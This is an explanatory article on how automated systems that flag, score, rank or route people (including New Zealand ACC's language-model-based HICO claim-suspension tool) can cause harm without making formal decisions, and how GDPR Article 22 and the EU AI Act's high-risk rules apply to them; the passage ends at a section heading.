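# Harm from AI systems that flag, rank, route or score people without making a formal decision

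## What it means for an AI system to make no formal decision

Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use automated systems to sort the people they deal with. Many of these systems only flag cases for attention, estimate how likely it is that something is wrong, rank cases, or send them to one office instead of another. A person then makes the formal decision, which is the act that settles the case, such as refusing a claim, closing an account or granting a visa. Much of the law on automated systems is based on formal decisions, so a system that doesn't make them can cause someone to lose income or liberty without triggering the legal duties that apply to automated decisions.

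In a hypothetical benefit claim, a school canteen cook who has lost half her working hours applies for help with her rent and fills in the form correctly. Before any official opens the file, software can flag, rank, route or score it.

The software can flag a claim, which means marking it for attention, checking or restriction. It compares the earnings the claimant declared with the figure her employer sent to the tax office, and the two differ because the employer entered some back pay in the wrong month. The software can also score the claim. A fraud score is a number that estimates how likely a claim, payment or account is to be fraudulent. Hers is 71 out of 100, because earlier claimants with a similar household and work history often had errors in their files. It can rank the claim against others. The office has staff to investigate forty claims that week, and hers is thirty-eighth when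 the software sorts them by score. In a week with more suspicious-looking claims, nobody would have looked at it. The software can also route the claim, here to a compliance unit that asks for six months of bank statements before it considers paying anything.

Nobody has refused her claim. An official will grant or refuse it some weeks later, and that will be the formal decision.

In practice these functions overlap. An office can use the same score to flag people who cross a threshold, rank them, or route them to different desks by score band. The functions are still worth separating because they affect people differently. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, examined automated systems in European migration and asylum offices and found authorities using the word "triage" for two quite different practices. One was routing, which accuses nobody. After Brexit, the UK used software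 to assign EU residents' settlement applications to caseworkers, with the more complex files going to more senior officers. The other practice was marking applicants as suspects for investigation. Palmiotto calls this "automated suspicion" and argues that the milder word "triage" draws attention away from what such tools are for.

### What the law attaches to a decision

A decision-focused rule imposes duties only when a system makes a decision about a person or influences such a decision to a stated degree. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Palmiotto explains that, where Article 22 applies, the organisation must tell people that an automated system is making decisions about them and give them meaningful information about its logic and the likely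 consequences. They can also have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

These rights would help the cook considerably. She would learn that software had compared her earnings with another record and that the payroll figure was the reason she was flagged, and she would have somewhere to send her payslip to contest it. But the rights would not guarantee that anything changed. Under the GDPR's predecessor, according to Bygrave (2000) in *Minding the machine*, a person who objected successfully could only oblige the organisation to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

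Rules of this kind began in France. The *Rapport Tricot* (1975), an official report that preceded the legislation, describes strong reactions in the press and among the public in early 1974 to plans to extend the government's use of computers. *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* barred courts from basing any judgment of human conduct on automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private companies could use such processing, provided it was not the sole basis of their decision. The Act also let people know and dispute "the data and logic used in automatic processing" when someone asserted the results against them. This provision does not mention a decision, so on a plain reading it could cover a flag that an agency holds against a claimant.

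Few countries copied France at first; Bygrave names Spain and Portugal as ones that did. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive then required every member state to give people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on processing meant to evaluate something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018, stayed close to that wording.

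Bygrave quotes the reasons the European Commission gave while drafting the directive. In 1990 the Commission worried that people would lose any influence over institutions that judged them only by their "data shadow", the image of them held in records. In 1992 it added that computer output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so officials may give it too much weight and abdicate their responsibility.

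The protection probably depends on a decision partly because of legal habit, since neither worry explains by itself why it should. Bygrave observes that the 1995 rule, unlike most data protection law, resembles the traditional law on government decision-making. A decision is convenient to regulate because it has a date, an author and an addressee, so the author can be required to give reasons and the addressee can appeal. The cook's place in the queue has none of these, and she may never learn that there was a queue.

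Outside the courts, every version of the rule on automated decisions, from 1978 to the GDPR, has covered only decisions based solely on automated processing. That condition does not fit well with the Commission's 1992 worry that officials would trust the machine too much, because an official is then involved in the decision. Bygrave reads "solely" more broadly, to include a decision that a person signs without actively assessing the machine's result.

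In its 1992 commentary, the Commission said that a lender who relies on scoring should protect applicants who score badly, for example by holding back the final answer until someone has made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. It also treated ranking job applicants solely on a personality test as contrary to the rule, even though the hiring decision came later.

The rule never settled where preparation ends and decision begins. Bygrave warned that decisions can be hard to distinguish from the plans, suggestions or advice that lead up to them or pre-empt them. Two decades later, Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, described the same problem in processes with several stages, some manual and some automated. It is unclear which stage counts as the decision, and focusing on the last one can distract from earlier stages that have already ruled out some outcomes.

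### Three claims that people run together

An organisation defending such a system may say that the system makes no decision, that the law does not cover it, or that it is low-risk. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that a system makes no decision describes its function, and it is often true. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Palmiotto reports that when campaigners challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". This may have described the software accurately, but the risk level determined how closely an officer examined the application, and applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020,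 before a court could hear the case and test this defence.

The claim that the law does not cover a system is only sometimes true, and it means little until someone says which law. Article 22's particular safeguards do fall away when an official with real authority to disagree weighs other material before deciding. Much else remains:

- The GDPR's general principles, its transparency duties and its demand for a legal basis apply to any processing of personal data, decision or no decision, as Mireille Hildebrandt stressed when reviewing Binns and Veale's article in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, in 2022.
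- An organisation may have to carry out an impact assessment even though a human takes the final decision. The UK data protection regulator says so in the ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, with reference to systematic and extensive evaluation of people on which significant decisions are based.
- A score can itself count as a decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score does so where it plays a determining role in whether a bank lends, a ruling explained in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by English barristers.

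Discrimination law also applies without an automated decision; the Home Office itself argued that its visa tool complied with the Equality Act. But Palmiotto concludes that software that only assigns files to caseworkers falls outside both Article 22 and the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

A system's risk depends on what its output leads to, which can be serious even when the system makes no formal decision. A European Commission presentation on migration, which Palmiotto cites, rated automated case management as low-risk because an official who received an unsuitable file would pass it to a colleague. That reasoning holds in an office where the mistake is visible, someone has a reason to correct it, and nothing happens to the applicant in the meantime. It fails in Palmiotto's counterexample, an emergency department, where a patient who needs urgent care but gets a green code instead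 of a red one may be harmed while waiting. It also fails for flags, as when couples whom a Home Office tool marked as a possible sham marriage faced interviews, home visits or a delay of up to seventy days to their wedding before anyone had established that the marriage was a sham.

The EU AI Act joins the two ideas. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system in a listed high-risk use can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health or behaviour. The cook's fraud score would be an example of profiling.

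Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) takes the opposite position from the Commission's presentation. It argues that selecting people for extra scrutiny already treats them differently, so human review before the final decision comes too late to prevent that. Amnesty wants states to ban risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration altogether. The point about timing holds whether or not one accepts the ban. But it does not show that every selection is harmful, since an agency that checks claims must choose which ones to check, and random checks also affect honest people. How much harm a flag does depends on how much the check burdens the person and how often the flag is wrong.

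Two terms describe that second quantity. A false positive is a person or case that the system flags although nothing is wrong. The cook was a false positive because her form was correct and her employer made the error.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. When precision is low, most of the people who go through the check were flagged wrongly.

Both terms depend on what the agency counts as "wrong". Amnesty International notes that fraud models often use involuntary mistakes in claims as a stand-in for fraud. An agency that does this can record a flag as correct when the claimant only misread a question on a form.

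### Data matching, fixed rules and machine learning

Some of the best-documented cases of harm from flags involve no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme used data matching, in which software compares two records about the same person and reports any difference. It compared tax records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency. A fixed rule applies a condition that somebody wrote down, such as "check every claimant who has moved twice in a year". Machine learning derives patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. In the invented claim, data matching produced the flag on the cook's earnings, and a learned model could have produced her score.

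Another distinction may matter more to the person affected. Amnesty International separates checks on facts about an individual from estimates based on how similar people have behaved. A mismatch between an employer's report and a claimant's is a fact about that claimant, and Amnesty accepts it as a legitimate reason to ask for documents. The rule about people who have moved twice is a guess from group behaviour, even though no model learned it.

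The term "fraud detection" covers two kinds of comparison. A bank looking for card fraud compares a payment with the cardholder's own habits. A benefits agency looking for anomalies tends to compare a household with an administrative norm for the whole population, and in Amnesty's view the households that stand out are often just demographically different.

Data-matching cases are still evidence about flagging, because much of what follows a flag does not depend on how the software produced it. The agency chooses whether to stop payment, how long the claimant has to reply and who must prove what. The official who opens the file sees the flag and has to decide how far to trust it. Amnesty accepts factual checks but warns that combining automated fraud detection with punitive enforcement puts people who rely on benefits at serious risk, and it insists that the burden of proving fraud stay with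 the state. It adds that even factual rules can fall more heavily on marginalised groups and need to be tested for this.

A data-matching scheme can show what a wrong flag does to people and how hard it is to undo, but not how often a learned model would be wrong, or about whom. A model's result may also be harder to contest. The cook can answer a mismatch with a payslip, but a score of 71 gives her no particular fact to correct.

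The technology also affects which laws apply. Palmiotto notes that the GDPR's protection applies whatever the technology, while the AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI. In a review, Hildebrandt warned of the gap that opens if AI legislation leaves out deterministic systems, which follow fixed rules. An agency could then avoid some of its duties by replacing a learned model with a handwritten rule, while still sending claimants the same letters. The boundary between learned models and fixed rules is also blurring. Academic reviewers of Amnesty's report pointed out that people increasingly rely on large language models to define the rules.

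## Tracing what happens to a person after the system's output

To judge whether a system that makes no formal decision needs oversight, someone has to follow its output until it reaches a person's income, treatment or time. Organisations' own descriptions tend to stop too early. They explain that the software flags a claim and a member of staff takes over, which leaves out what the flag does to the claimant in the meantime and how it affects the member of staff. Six questions fill the gap:

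1. What are all the outputs? A tool that flags claims may also store a score, write a summary, set a priority or open a task for someone.
2. Who or what receives each output? When the recipient is another program, the output can take effect without anyone reading it.
3. What changes for the person before a human looks? A payment may stop, or a claim may leave the ordinary queue.
4. What does the human reviewer see? This includes the file and the flag, but also the question the reviewer has to answer and the time allowed for it.
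5. What happens if nobody acts? Either the person carries on as before or the restriction stays in place.
6. How can the person object? They need to know that the output exists, and an objection helps much less if the money stays away while someone considers it.

The list of outputs is easy to get wrong because one output can have several uses. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is the state insurer that pays for treatment and lost earnings after an injury. ACC's *We're using a predictive modelling tool to better support our clients, faster* describes a model that estimates which injured people need a phone call, what type of case owner should assist them and how long their claims should last. The NZ Herald investigated an ACC prediction tool of this kind and found that staff also used the expected duration for "proactive management" of people who were recovering too slowly,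 which a list containing only the phone calls would miss.

The default determines who pays for a backlog. If payments continue until someone acts, a slow office costs the agency money. If they stay suspended, the claimant goes without the money and the agency has less reason to hurry.

### How an output harms without deciding

Delay is the simplest route to harm. The canteen cook may get her rent help in the end, but her rent falls due while the compliance unit checks her claim. Suspending payments during checks is usually worse, because it takes away money that someone already lives on. While the suspension lasts, the person is no better off than after a refusal, even if the agency regards it as a pause.

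When people are asked for proof, they have to do the work of getting it and pay for it, and those who can't get the right document may lose money they are entitled to. The public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported on a man whose payments ACC had stopped after a concussion. He got a second opinion that linked his symptoms to the concussion, and an independent review overturned ACC's decision. Two months later his payments still hadn't resumed, and his savings were gone. ACC had made a formal decision in his case, and nothing links it to an AI tool, but a flag that leads to a demand for medical proof can leave someone with the same expense.

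Heavier scrutiny can do harm even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two claimants have the same gap in their medical records, and an official examines only the one the software flagged. The flagged claimant loses her payments, while the other keeps his. The official may have applied the rules correctly, but the software determined which claimant had to meet them.

People whom the system never flagged can also lose their place in a queue. An office has a fixed number of working hours, so each case that moves up the list pushes others down.

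A record can follow the person long after the check that produced it. If the office clears the cook but leaves the compliance referral on her file, the next official or the next model may treat it as a warning sign. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, from the American health policy organisation KFF, gives a related warning that even purely administrative uses of AI by health insurers can lead to wrong decisions if the data is incorrect or lacks key information.

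### Following a flag through ACC's HICO tool

ACC uses a tool called Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes (HICO) to find people whose weekly compensation, the payment that replaces lost earnings, it might be able to suspend. ACC began a trial in October 2025 and has used the tool in full since June 2026. Most of the public detail comes from internal ACC documents that Bradley (2026) described in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants*, an RNZ investigation. According to one document, the model should identify claims that can be "suspended quickly by the clinical advisors".

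HICO runs on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a large language model from Anthropic. The model processes medical notes, letters from health providers, scans and transcripts of "recovery check-in" conversations between clients and their case managers. If a client mentions during a check-in that she managed an hour of gardening, she could be supplying evidence against her own claim.

The trial covered people with bruises, sprains or strains who had received weekly compensation for 70 to 365 days, had been scanned in the past six months, and held a current medical certificate indicating that they would remain unable to work. ACC excluded severe injuries, complex claims and several sensitive categories. The live version covers minor injuries from 50 days onwards.

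Everyone in the trial had a medical certificate from a clinician saying they were still unable to work, so the dispute was mostly about the cause. ACC can stop paying someone who still can't work if the injury it covers is no longer the reason. A flag can therefore be correct under the rules and still leave someone with neither wages nor compensation.

In the trial, the model gave each claim one of three labels: "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". Claims labelled "suspend" went to manual review. No label identified a client who needed more treatment or a new diagnosis, so a reviewer would have had to notice that without the tool's help. The system also created an "Auto Alert" task for a case manager, who looked at the claim before sending it to a clinical advisor. Staff had to mark the task high priority and review the claim within 72 hours.

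HICO does not itself delay or suspend anyone's money, which counts in its favour, and nothing in the published account suggests that payments stop before a human review. It could harm people mainly by exposing them to heavier scrutiny. The 72-hour rule might also push other clients' requests down the advisors' lists, but there are no public figures on this.

The wording of the review deserves as much attention as the software. ACC told staff who referred a claim to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury". The clinical advisor then received a pre-written question about whether the clinical information supported the view that the client's symptoms were due to the covered injury.

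This wording matters most when the file contains little information. Suppose the notes don't show whether a shoulder strain still causes a client's pain. If ACC asks whether the information supports a link, the advisor can honestly answer no, which favours suspending payments. If ACC asks whether the information shows that the link has ended, the advisor can also honestly answer no, which favours continuing them.

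ACC's policy on suspensions, which ACC (2023) released in response to an information request, favours continued payment in such a case. Medical evidence must "clearly establish" that the covered injury no longer causes the client's condition. Staff who suspect another cause should check with the treating provider, and they may not suspend support merely because a medical report mentions degeneration. The statute makes suspension easier, because the clause Smith quoted in another information request, *Policy and implementation of section 117 (1)*, lets ACC suspend an entitlement if it is "not satisfied", on the information it holds, that the person is still entitled. The pre-written question is closer to the statute than to the policy. Advisors who know the policy may apply it anyway, and ACC may have changed it since 2023, so anyone assessing HICO should ask which standard the reviewers use.

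It is also unclear from Bradley's account whether reviewers saw the word "suspend" or only the alert. ACC blacked out the prompts that instruct the model, citing a need to prevent "improper gain or improper advantage", so outsiders can't check what the model treats as a reason to flag someone. An assessor with more access could start with the internal reviews, since ACC's own rules for generative AI require it to put large-scale uses before its Ethics Panel beforehand. *Comprehensive Inquiry into the Use, Deployment, Governance, and Future Plans* (Jones, 2025) asked ACC for a register of its AI trials in October 2025, the month the trial began, and the request website lists the response as long overdue.

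If nobody acts on an alert, payments should continue, since only staff can suspend them. ACC hasn't made public what it does when the 72 hours run out.

The client's chance to object comes late. Community Law, a New Zealand legal advice service, explains that ACC must give written notice a reasonable time before it suspends an entitlement. ACC's *Request an independent review* states that the client then has three months from the decision to apply for a review. Both safeguards apply to the suspension, not the flag, so a client whom the reviewer clears may never learn that software had flagged them.

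ACC's *How we assess claims* describes a system that accepts straightforward new claims and passes complex ones to staff. It cannot decline a claim, and people can see the score it gives them. Its worst direct effect is making someone wait for a staff member. Both this system and HICO leave refusals to staff, but tracing their outputs shows that HICO needs much closer oversight.

### What ACC and its critics dispute

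ACC says HICO only flags cases. Its deputy chief executive for technology and data, Michael Dreyer, told Bradley that any recommendation to suspend comes from a case manager, and that a review can also end with no action or with extra rehabilitation or financial support. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports an interview with another deputy chief executive, Michael Frampton, who described HICO as a more efficient way to choose claims for reviews that ACC has always carried out. He said half of the flagged claims led to no change. In the other half, staff increased, modified or suspended entitlements, but he could not say how many claims fell into each group.

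The public accounts are not entirely consistent. Bradley gives the number of flagged claims as 2,177 in one place and 2,117 in another. Frampton's figure of 2,100 is closer to the lower number but does not settle which is correct. ACC told Bradley that the tool was "fully operational", but a week later Walton reported that Frampton had described it as in use on a trial basis. An assessor should establish whether the tool was on trial, because organisations often oversee trials less closely.

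Dreyer may be right that staff make every recommendation in the live system. The trial is harder to describe that way, because the model output the word "suspend" and one stated goal was to "increase the percentage" of suspensions under section 117.

Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents ACC clients, objects mainly to that goal. NEWS WIRE's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting, quotes him as accepting that human control of the final decision is an important safeguard. But he complains that ACC could have used the technology to find missed diagnoses or treatment and is instead "effectively selecting people to exit". The purposes of the *Accident Compensation Act 2001* include restoring claimants' health and independence as far as practicable and paying fair compensation during rehabilitation.

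Forster had raised a more specific problem a year earlier, in RNZ's *ACC's use of AI to help decide who gets help shocks advocate* (2025). A person ACC has recorded as having a sprain may actually have a prolapsed disc or a torn tendon. HICO's exclusions don't protect that person, because the tool screens minor injuries and the wrong diagnosis classes theirs as minor. The old record then makes a long absence from work look suspicious, when it may be a sign that a doctor missed something. A careful advisor could catch the error, but the pre-written question directs attention to whether the sprain explains the symptoms, which it doesn't in this case.

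ACC replies that the tool keeps entitlements accurate. It also argued, in a privacy assessment quoted by NEWS WIRE, that people who stay on compensation longer than they need are "vulnerable to losing their pre-injury role". That argument is reasonable for someone who has recovered and could return to work, but weaker for a client who still can't do the job and whose payments end because ACC attributes the incapacity to another condition.

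Critics can also overstate the tool's reach. Suspension letters rose from 26,305 in 2024 to 54,139 in 2025, before ACC put HICO into full use, and reached 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. Even if every changed claim ended in suspension, HICO would have contributed to only about 1,050 suspensions, less than 2% of the 2026 letters. Frampton attributes part of the increase to a newer practice of sending the letter when a medical certificate expires. Forster believes thousands of clients may not know AI played a part in their suspension. That is more than is possible under ACC's figures for HICO, although the worry about secrecy is still valid.

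ACC's own comparison is no more helpful. Frampton compared the 2,100 flags with a year's 105,000 new claims for weekly compensation, but most of those claimants were never candidates for a flag. The final trial version flagged about half of the claims it screened.

### What the rise from 15% to 23.5% can show

ACC tried three versions of the model. Bradley reports that the first was highly aggressive and links it to a false positive figure of roughly 80%. This could mean that the tool flagged 80% of the claims it screened, most of them wrongly, as NEWS WIRE understood it, or that 80% of its flags were wrong. Either way, the people who checked the flags rejected most of them, so they were not simply accepting the tool's output. The second version flagged far fewer claims, and ACC settled on a third that it considered more "balanced".

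Clinical advisors recommended suspension in about 15% of claims when staff reviewed them manually, and in 23.5% with HICO. Bradley treats the increase as evidence that the tool is much better than staff at finding claims to suspend, which may be true.

HICO can search far more files than a case manager can, so its 1,000 claims may include 85 more people who are no longer eligible. But the same increase could appear even if the two groups contained equal numbers of ineligible people, because advisors who receive a claim as a high-priority alert, with a question that favours suspension, might recommend suspending 85 people they would otherwise have left alone. Both effects could also contribute, in any proportion.

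The groups may differ for other reasons too. HICO's trial was limited to minor injuries with a recent scan, and the published account does not show that the manually selected claims met the same conditions or came from the same months. ACC was also under political pressure throughout to slow the growth of long-term claims, which could have made advisors stricter regardless of the software.

More data of the same kind would not show whether the tool chose files well or steered reviewers, because the figure counts recommendations whether or not they were correct. Either effect could raise the figure and would have met the trial's goal of more section 117 decisions. ACC itself listed over-reliance by staff among the tool's risks. It found no unfairness by gender, age or ethnicity, though it warned that some age groups were too small for certainty. That analysis tested whether the tool treats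 groups differently, so it would not detect steering that affected everyone equally.

To separate the explanations, a test would need to have reviewers judge comparable files with and without the flag, and independently check whether the suspensions were right. Appeals offer a partial check. NEWS WIRE's *ACC suspension letters near 70,000 this year, four times the 2021 total* (2026) reports ACC's claim that 73% of formal reviews indicate it is making the right decisions, while Forster says most of the clients he represented after recent suspensions overturned them with medical evidence, sometimes after months. Neither claim is specific to HICO, and neither covers people who gave up without objecting. Later employment might offer another check, but ACC does not routinely track whether people work after they leave the scheme. It had no recorded reason for 5,085 of the 11,262 long-term claims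 that ended in 2025/26.

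## Checking a system against the EU AI Act

Once an assessor knows what a system's output does to people, the next step is to find out which legal duties apply. In the EU, many of these duties depend on whether the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. That depends mainly on what the provider, the body that develops the system or places it on the market, intends people to use it for, and not on whether the software makes a formal decision. Being classed as high-risk doesn't ban a system, but its provider must meet requirements on testing, data, records and human oversight. Deployers, the bodies that use high-risk systems, have their own duties.

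The assessor first checks whether the system's intended purpose is in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. A listed system is high-risk unless it meets one of the four conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption, and a system that profiles people can't use the exemption. The provider makes this assessment itself, and a national authority can later overrule it. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk under a separate rule, but that rule rarely applies to software that sorts claims.

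The most detailed guide to these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission consulted on the draft from 19 May to 23 July 2026 and, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December, so the classifications below are provisional.

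### From intended purpose to the list of uses

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The European Commission reads all of these together. If a vendor's terms of service forbid using its document assistant on benefit claims, but its brochure shows a benefits office sorting claims with it, that use would still be part of the intended purpose. A general-purpose product can also become high-risk if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

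To count as an AI system under the Act, software must infer from its input how to produce an output. The Act may therefore not cover the simple comparison of two earnings figures that flagged the canteen cook, but it would cover a learned model that produced her fraud score.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Working in one of these areas is not enough to make a system high-risk, since only the specific uses listed under each area count. The Commission can add uses, but only through a formal procedure. For people who need money or services, the relevant part is usually point 5, which lists four:

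- **5(a):** evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them, when a public authority does this or someone does it on the authority's behalf;
- **5(b):** evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except to detect financial fraud;
- **5(c):** assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance;
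- **5(d):** classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients.

The cook's application falls under point 5(a) because the European Commission counts housing benefits as essential. To explain why this point exists, the Commission mentions people being wrongly found ineligible, singled out for further inspection, or put in a lower-priority category. The last two harms can happen without a formal decision.

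The draft then gives an example in which software checks applications for benefits such as sickness pay and flags some for irregularities or signs of fraud. A human case handler assesses whether each flagged application is fraudulent. The Commission still classifies the system as high-risk because the flag determines which applications face "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal". An assessor would find these same effects by tracing what happens after the system flags an application.

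The Act treats scoring and ranking the same way. A tool that scores applicants for social housing or unemployment benefit by their likelihood of fraud or long-term dependency is high-risk. A tool that assesses income support applications and ranks them when the office is short of staff is also high-risk, because the ranking affects when people get the money and whether it comes in time.

Routing is harder to classify. A tool that only indicates which office or official should assess an application falls outside point 5(a), because it doesn't evaluate eligibility. But the Commission classes a tool as high-risk if it assesses healthcare applications to determine which ones an outside body should examine in depth, even though a case handler makes the referral. The two tools may look alike on a workflow diagram, but only the second judges the application in order to choose where to send it. The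 cook's file went to a compliance unit, so an assessor would need to know whether the software sent it there because the unit handles all rent claims from her district or because something about her looked suspicious.

Adding a human changes none of these results. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter a system's intended purpose or area of use. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight were enough to remove the high-risk label, a provider could escape the Act's other requirements by meeting that one. The human's role can still count as evidence that the software's task is minor, but the provider has to show that it really is.

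EU law does not apply to New Zealand's HICO tool, but a similar tool used by a public insurer in the EU would be high-risk under the Act. Point 5(a) covers reducing or revoking essential benefits, and the Commission's list of these includes sickness benefits, invalidity benefits and benefits for accidents at work. Software that labelled compensation claims "suspend" would therefore be covered, no matter how many clinical advisors read the files afterwards.

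The boundary of point 5(a) can seem arbitrary to claimants. The Commission excludes tax remission because it isn't a benefit as such, even where it gives people financial support. A state that helps low earners through the tax system could therefore run much the same checks on much the same households without coming under point 5(a).

### The four conditions of the exemption

A system listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk label if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission says these conditions should be read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says there is no separate test of how risky the system is. A good safety record therefore isn't grounds for an exemption, and a system that meets a condition can be exempt even though some risk remains.

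The conditions still have to fit the rule that an exempt system must not materially influence a decision, meaning that it must not affect the decision's substance and so its outcome. An organisation that says its tool "only assists" has not shown that the tool meets this rule, since assistance can affect the substance of a decision.

The exemption covers a system that performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year applied for, turning scanned pages into text or detecting duplicate documents. It no longer applies if the system makes a value judgement about material that matters to the decision. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is such a judgement, and the Commission considers scoring or ranking them to be one too.

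In one of the draft's examples, software that flags incomplete forms so that the office can return them to applicants could count as performing a narrow procedural task. That seems reasonable when a signature is missing, but it is more generous than it looks. If the software overlooks an attachment and the office sends back a complete form, the applicant loses days or weeks and perhaps misses a filing deadline. This can cost her money even though the flag isn't a judgement about her.

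A system may also improve the result of a completed human activity. The Commission's example is a writing assistant that polishes a manager's finished promotion report without changing the rating. The Commission notes that the legislators chose "improve" instead of "review", so the tool may refine the work but may not materially change the result or alter anyone's legal or economic position.

Systems that look for patterns in past decisions, or for departures from them, have more latitude. A school could use one to find out whether a teacher has started to grade unusually harshly. The software's findings may lead someone to replace the original assessment, so the limits are important. The human assessment must be complete before the software starts. The software may compare it with earlier decisions, but may not work out criteria from them and propose a new assessment. A person must then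 carry out a proper review of everything the first assessor considered. To support that review, the system must give information about the discrepancy, not just flag it.

For a flagging tool, agencies are most likely to claim the last condition, which covers preparatory tasks. An agency might argue that the software only prepares the file and an official assesses it. The European Commission accepts this argument for software that indexes, searches or links documents, or retrieves the legal provisions that apply to a type of claim. It rejects the argument once the system produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the individual case, because the system then plays a decisive role.

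The draft illustrates this distinction with two chatbots. One answers a case handler's factual questions about an application for healthcare benefits, such as the applicant's age. It is exempt as long as the case handler reviews the information. The other answers legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits. It is high-risk because its answers influence whether the person gets the benefit, even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision.

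The Commission assesses linked components, including those of AI agents, as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, so providers can't avoid these limits by splitting a tool into harmless-looking modules.

### Why profiling rules the exemption out

A listed system that profiles people is still high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. An AI system's processing is always automated, so the European Commission asks providers to check only whether the system uses personal data and whether it aims to evaluate something personal about someone. The evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

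Whether a system profiles people depends more on what it evaluates than on whose data it contains. Customs software that rates the risk of a consignment may use information about the businesses involved, but the Commission doesn't regard this as profiling because the software assesses the goods. A system can also profile people other than those it is meant to sort. In another example, a company uses software to check whether its hiring decisions depart from past patterns. That check could be exempt, but the software loses the exemption because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

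For fraud scores, this bar probably matters more than the four conditions. The cook's score profiles her, so it doesn't matter whether the score was preparatory.

The bar removes an exemption for systems already in Annex III, but it does not add other systems to the list. A system that profiles a company's customers in great detail can still fall outside the high-risk category if its use is not listed there.

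### What stays outside

A provider can class a system as not high-risk for either of two reasons. If the system's use is not listed in Annex III, the high-risk rules do not apply and the provider has nothing to register. If the use is listed but the system meets one of the conditions for exemption, the provider must document the reasons and register the system. The table gives the European Commission's position on the uses most relevant here.

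| Use | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging benefit applications for fraud checks | High-risk | The flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension |
| Assessing and ranking benefit applications | High-risk | The order affects when people get benefits, and whether they can |
| Detecting financial fraud, such as forged bank statements in loan applications | Outside | Point 5(b) makes an exception where fraud detection is the main purpose |
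| Detecting money laundering | Outside in most cases | The tool does not assess creditworthiness, and a firm that meets its own legal duty is not acting for the police |
| Handling health insurance claims | Outside | Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing, not claims |
| Allocating applications to case handlers | Outside | The tool indicates who should assess the application without evaluating eligibility |
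| Summarising medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | Exempt | The case handler must still review the relevant information |
| Summarising a conversation with an applicant | Exempt | The case handler was present and can check the summary |
| Translating benefit applications | Exempt | Translation is a necessary step but does not settle eligibility |

The rules on fraud detection are the least intuitive. A system that flags possible fraud is high-risk when a benefits agency uses it on benefit applications, but not when a lender uses it on loan applications. The lender's system is not high-risk even if its output later feeds into a creditworthiness assessment, as long as fraud detection is its main intended use. Someone whose genuine payslip is flagged as forged could therefore lose a loan without the high-risk duties applying, though they would have applied if a credit score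 had led to the same refusal.

This difference reflects the wording of Annex III more than the harm. Point 5(b) contains an exception for financial fraud, and points 5(a) and 5(c) do not. An insurer that builds fraud detection into a pricing tool therefore still has a high-risk system, unless the fraud feature is a separate system. In its discussion of insurance, the Commission says that fraud detection systems should not "in general" be high-risk. A vendor of benefit fraud software may quote that line, but the specific example of flagged benefit applications is much stronger evidence of how the Commission would treat its product.

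Anti-money-laundering tools fall outside point 5(b) because they don't assess creditworthiness. The European Commission says the fraud exception does not apply to them, because money laundering is not financial fraud and has its own EU legislation. A tool that also assessed creditworthiness could therefore fall under point 5(b). Anti-money-laundering tools don't normally count as law enforcement systems either. An accounting firm that is legally required to look for money laundering, for example, is acting on its own behalf. The result could differ if a public authority delegated the work to the firm or asked for its help in specific cases.

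The Commission concedes that software for handling health insurance claims might affect people's enjoyment of their insurance, but leaves it outside point 5(c) because checking whether a policy covers a claim is not the same as pricing the policy. Two patients with the same injury could therefore have different protection. Point 5(a) applies if a public body uses software to evaluate whether the first patient is entitled to a healthcare benefit. But if the second claims on a private policy, the insurer can use software to question the claim or calculate how much to pay without that software being high-risk.

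### Testing the summarising exemption on asylum interviews

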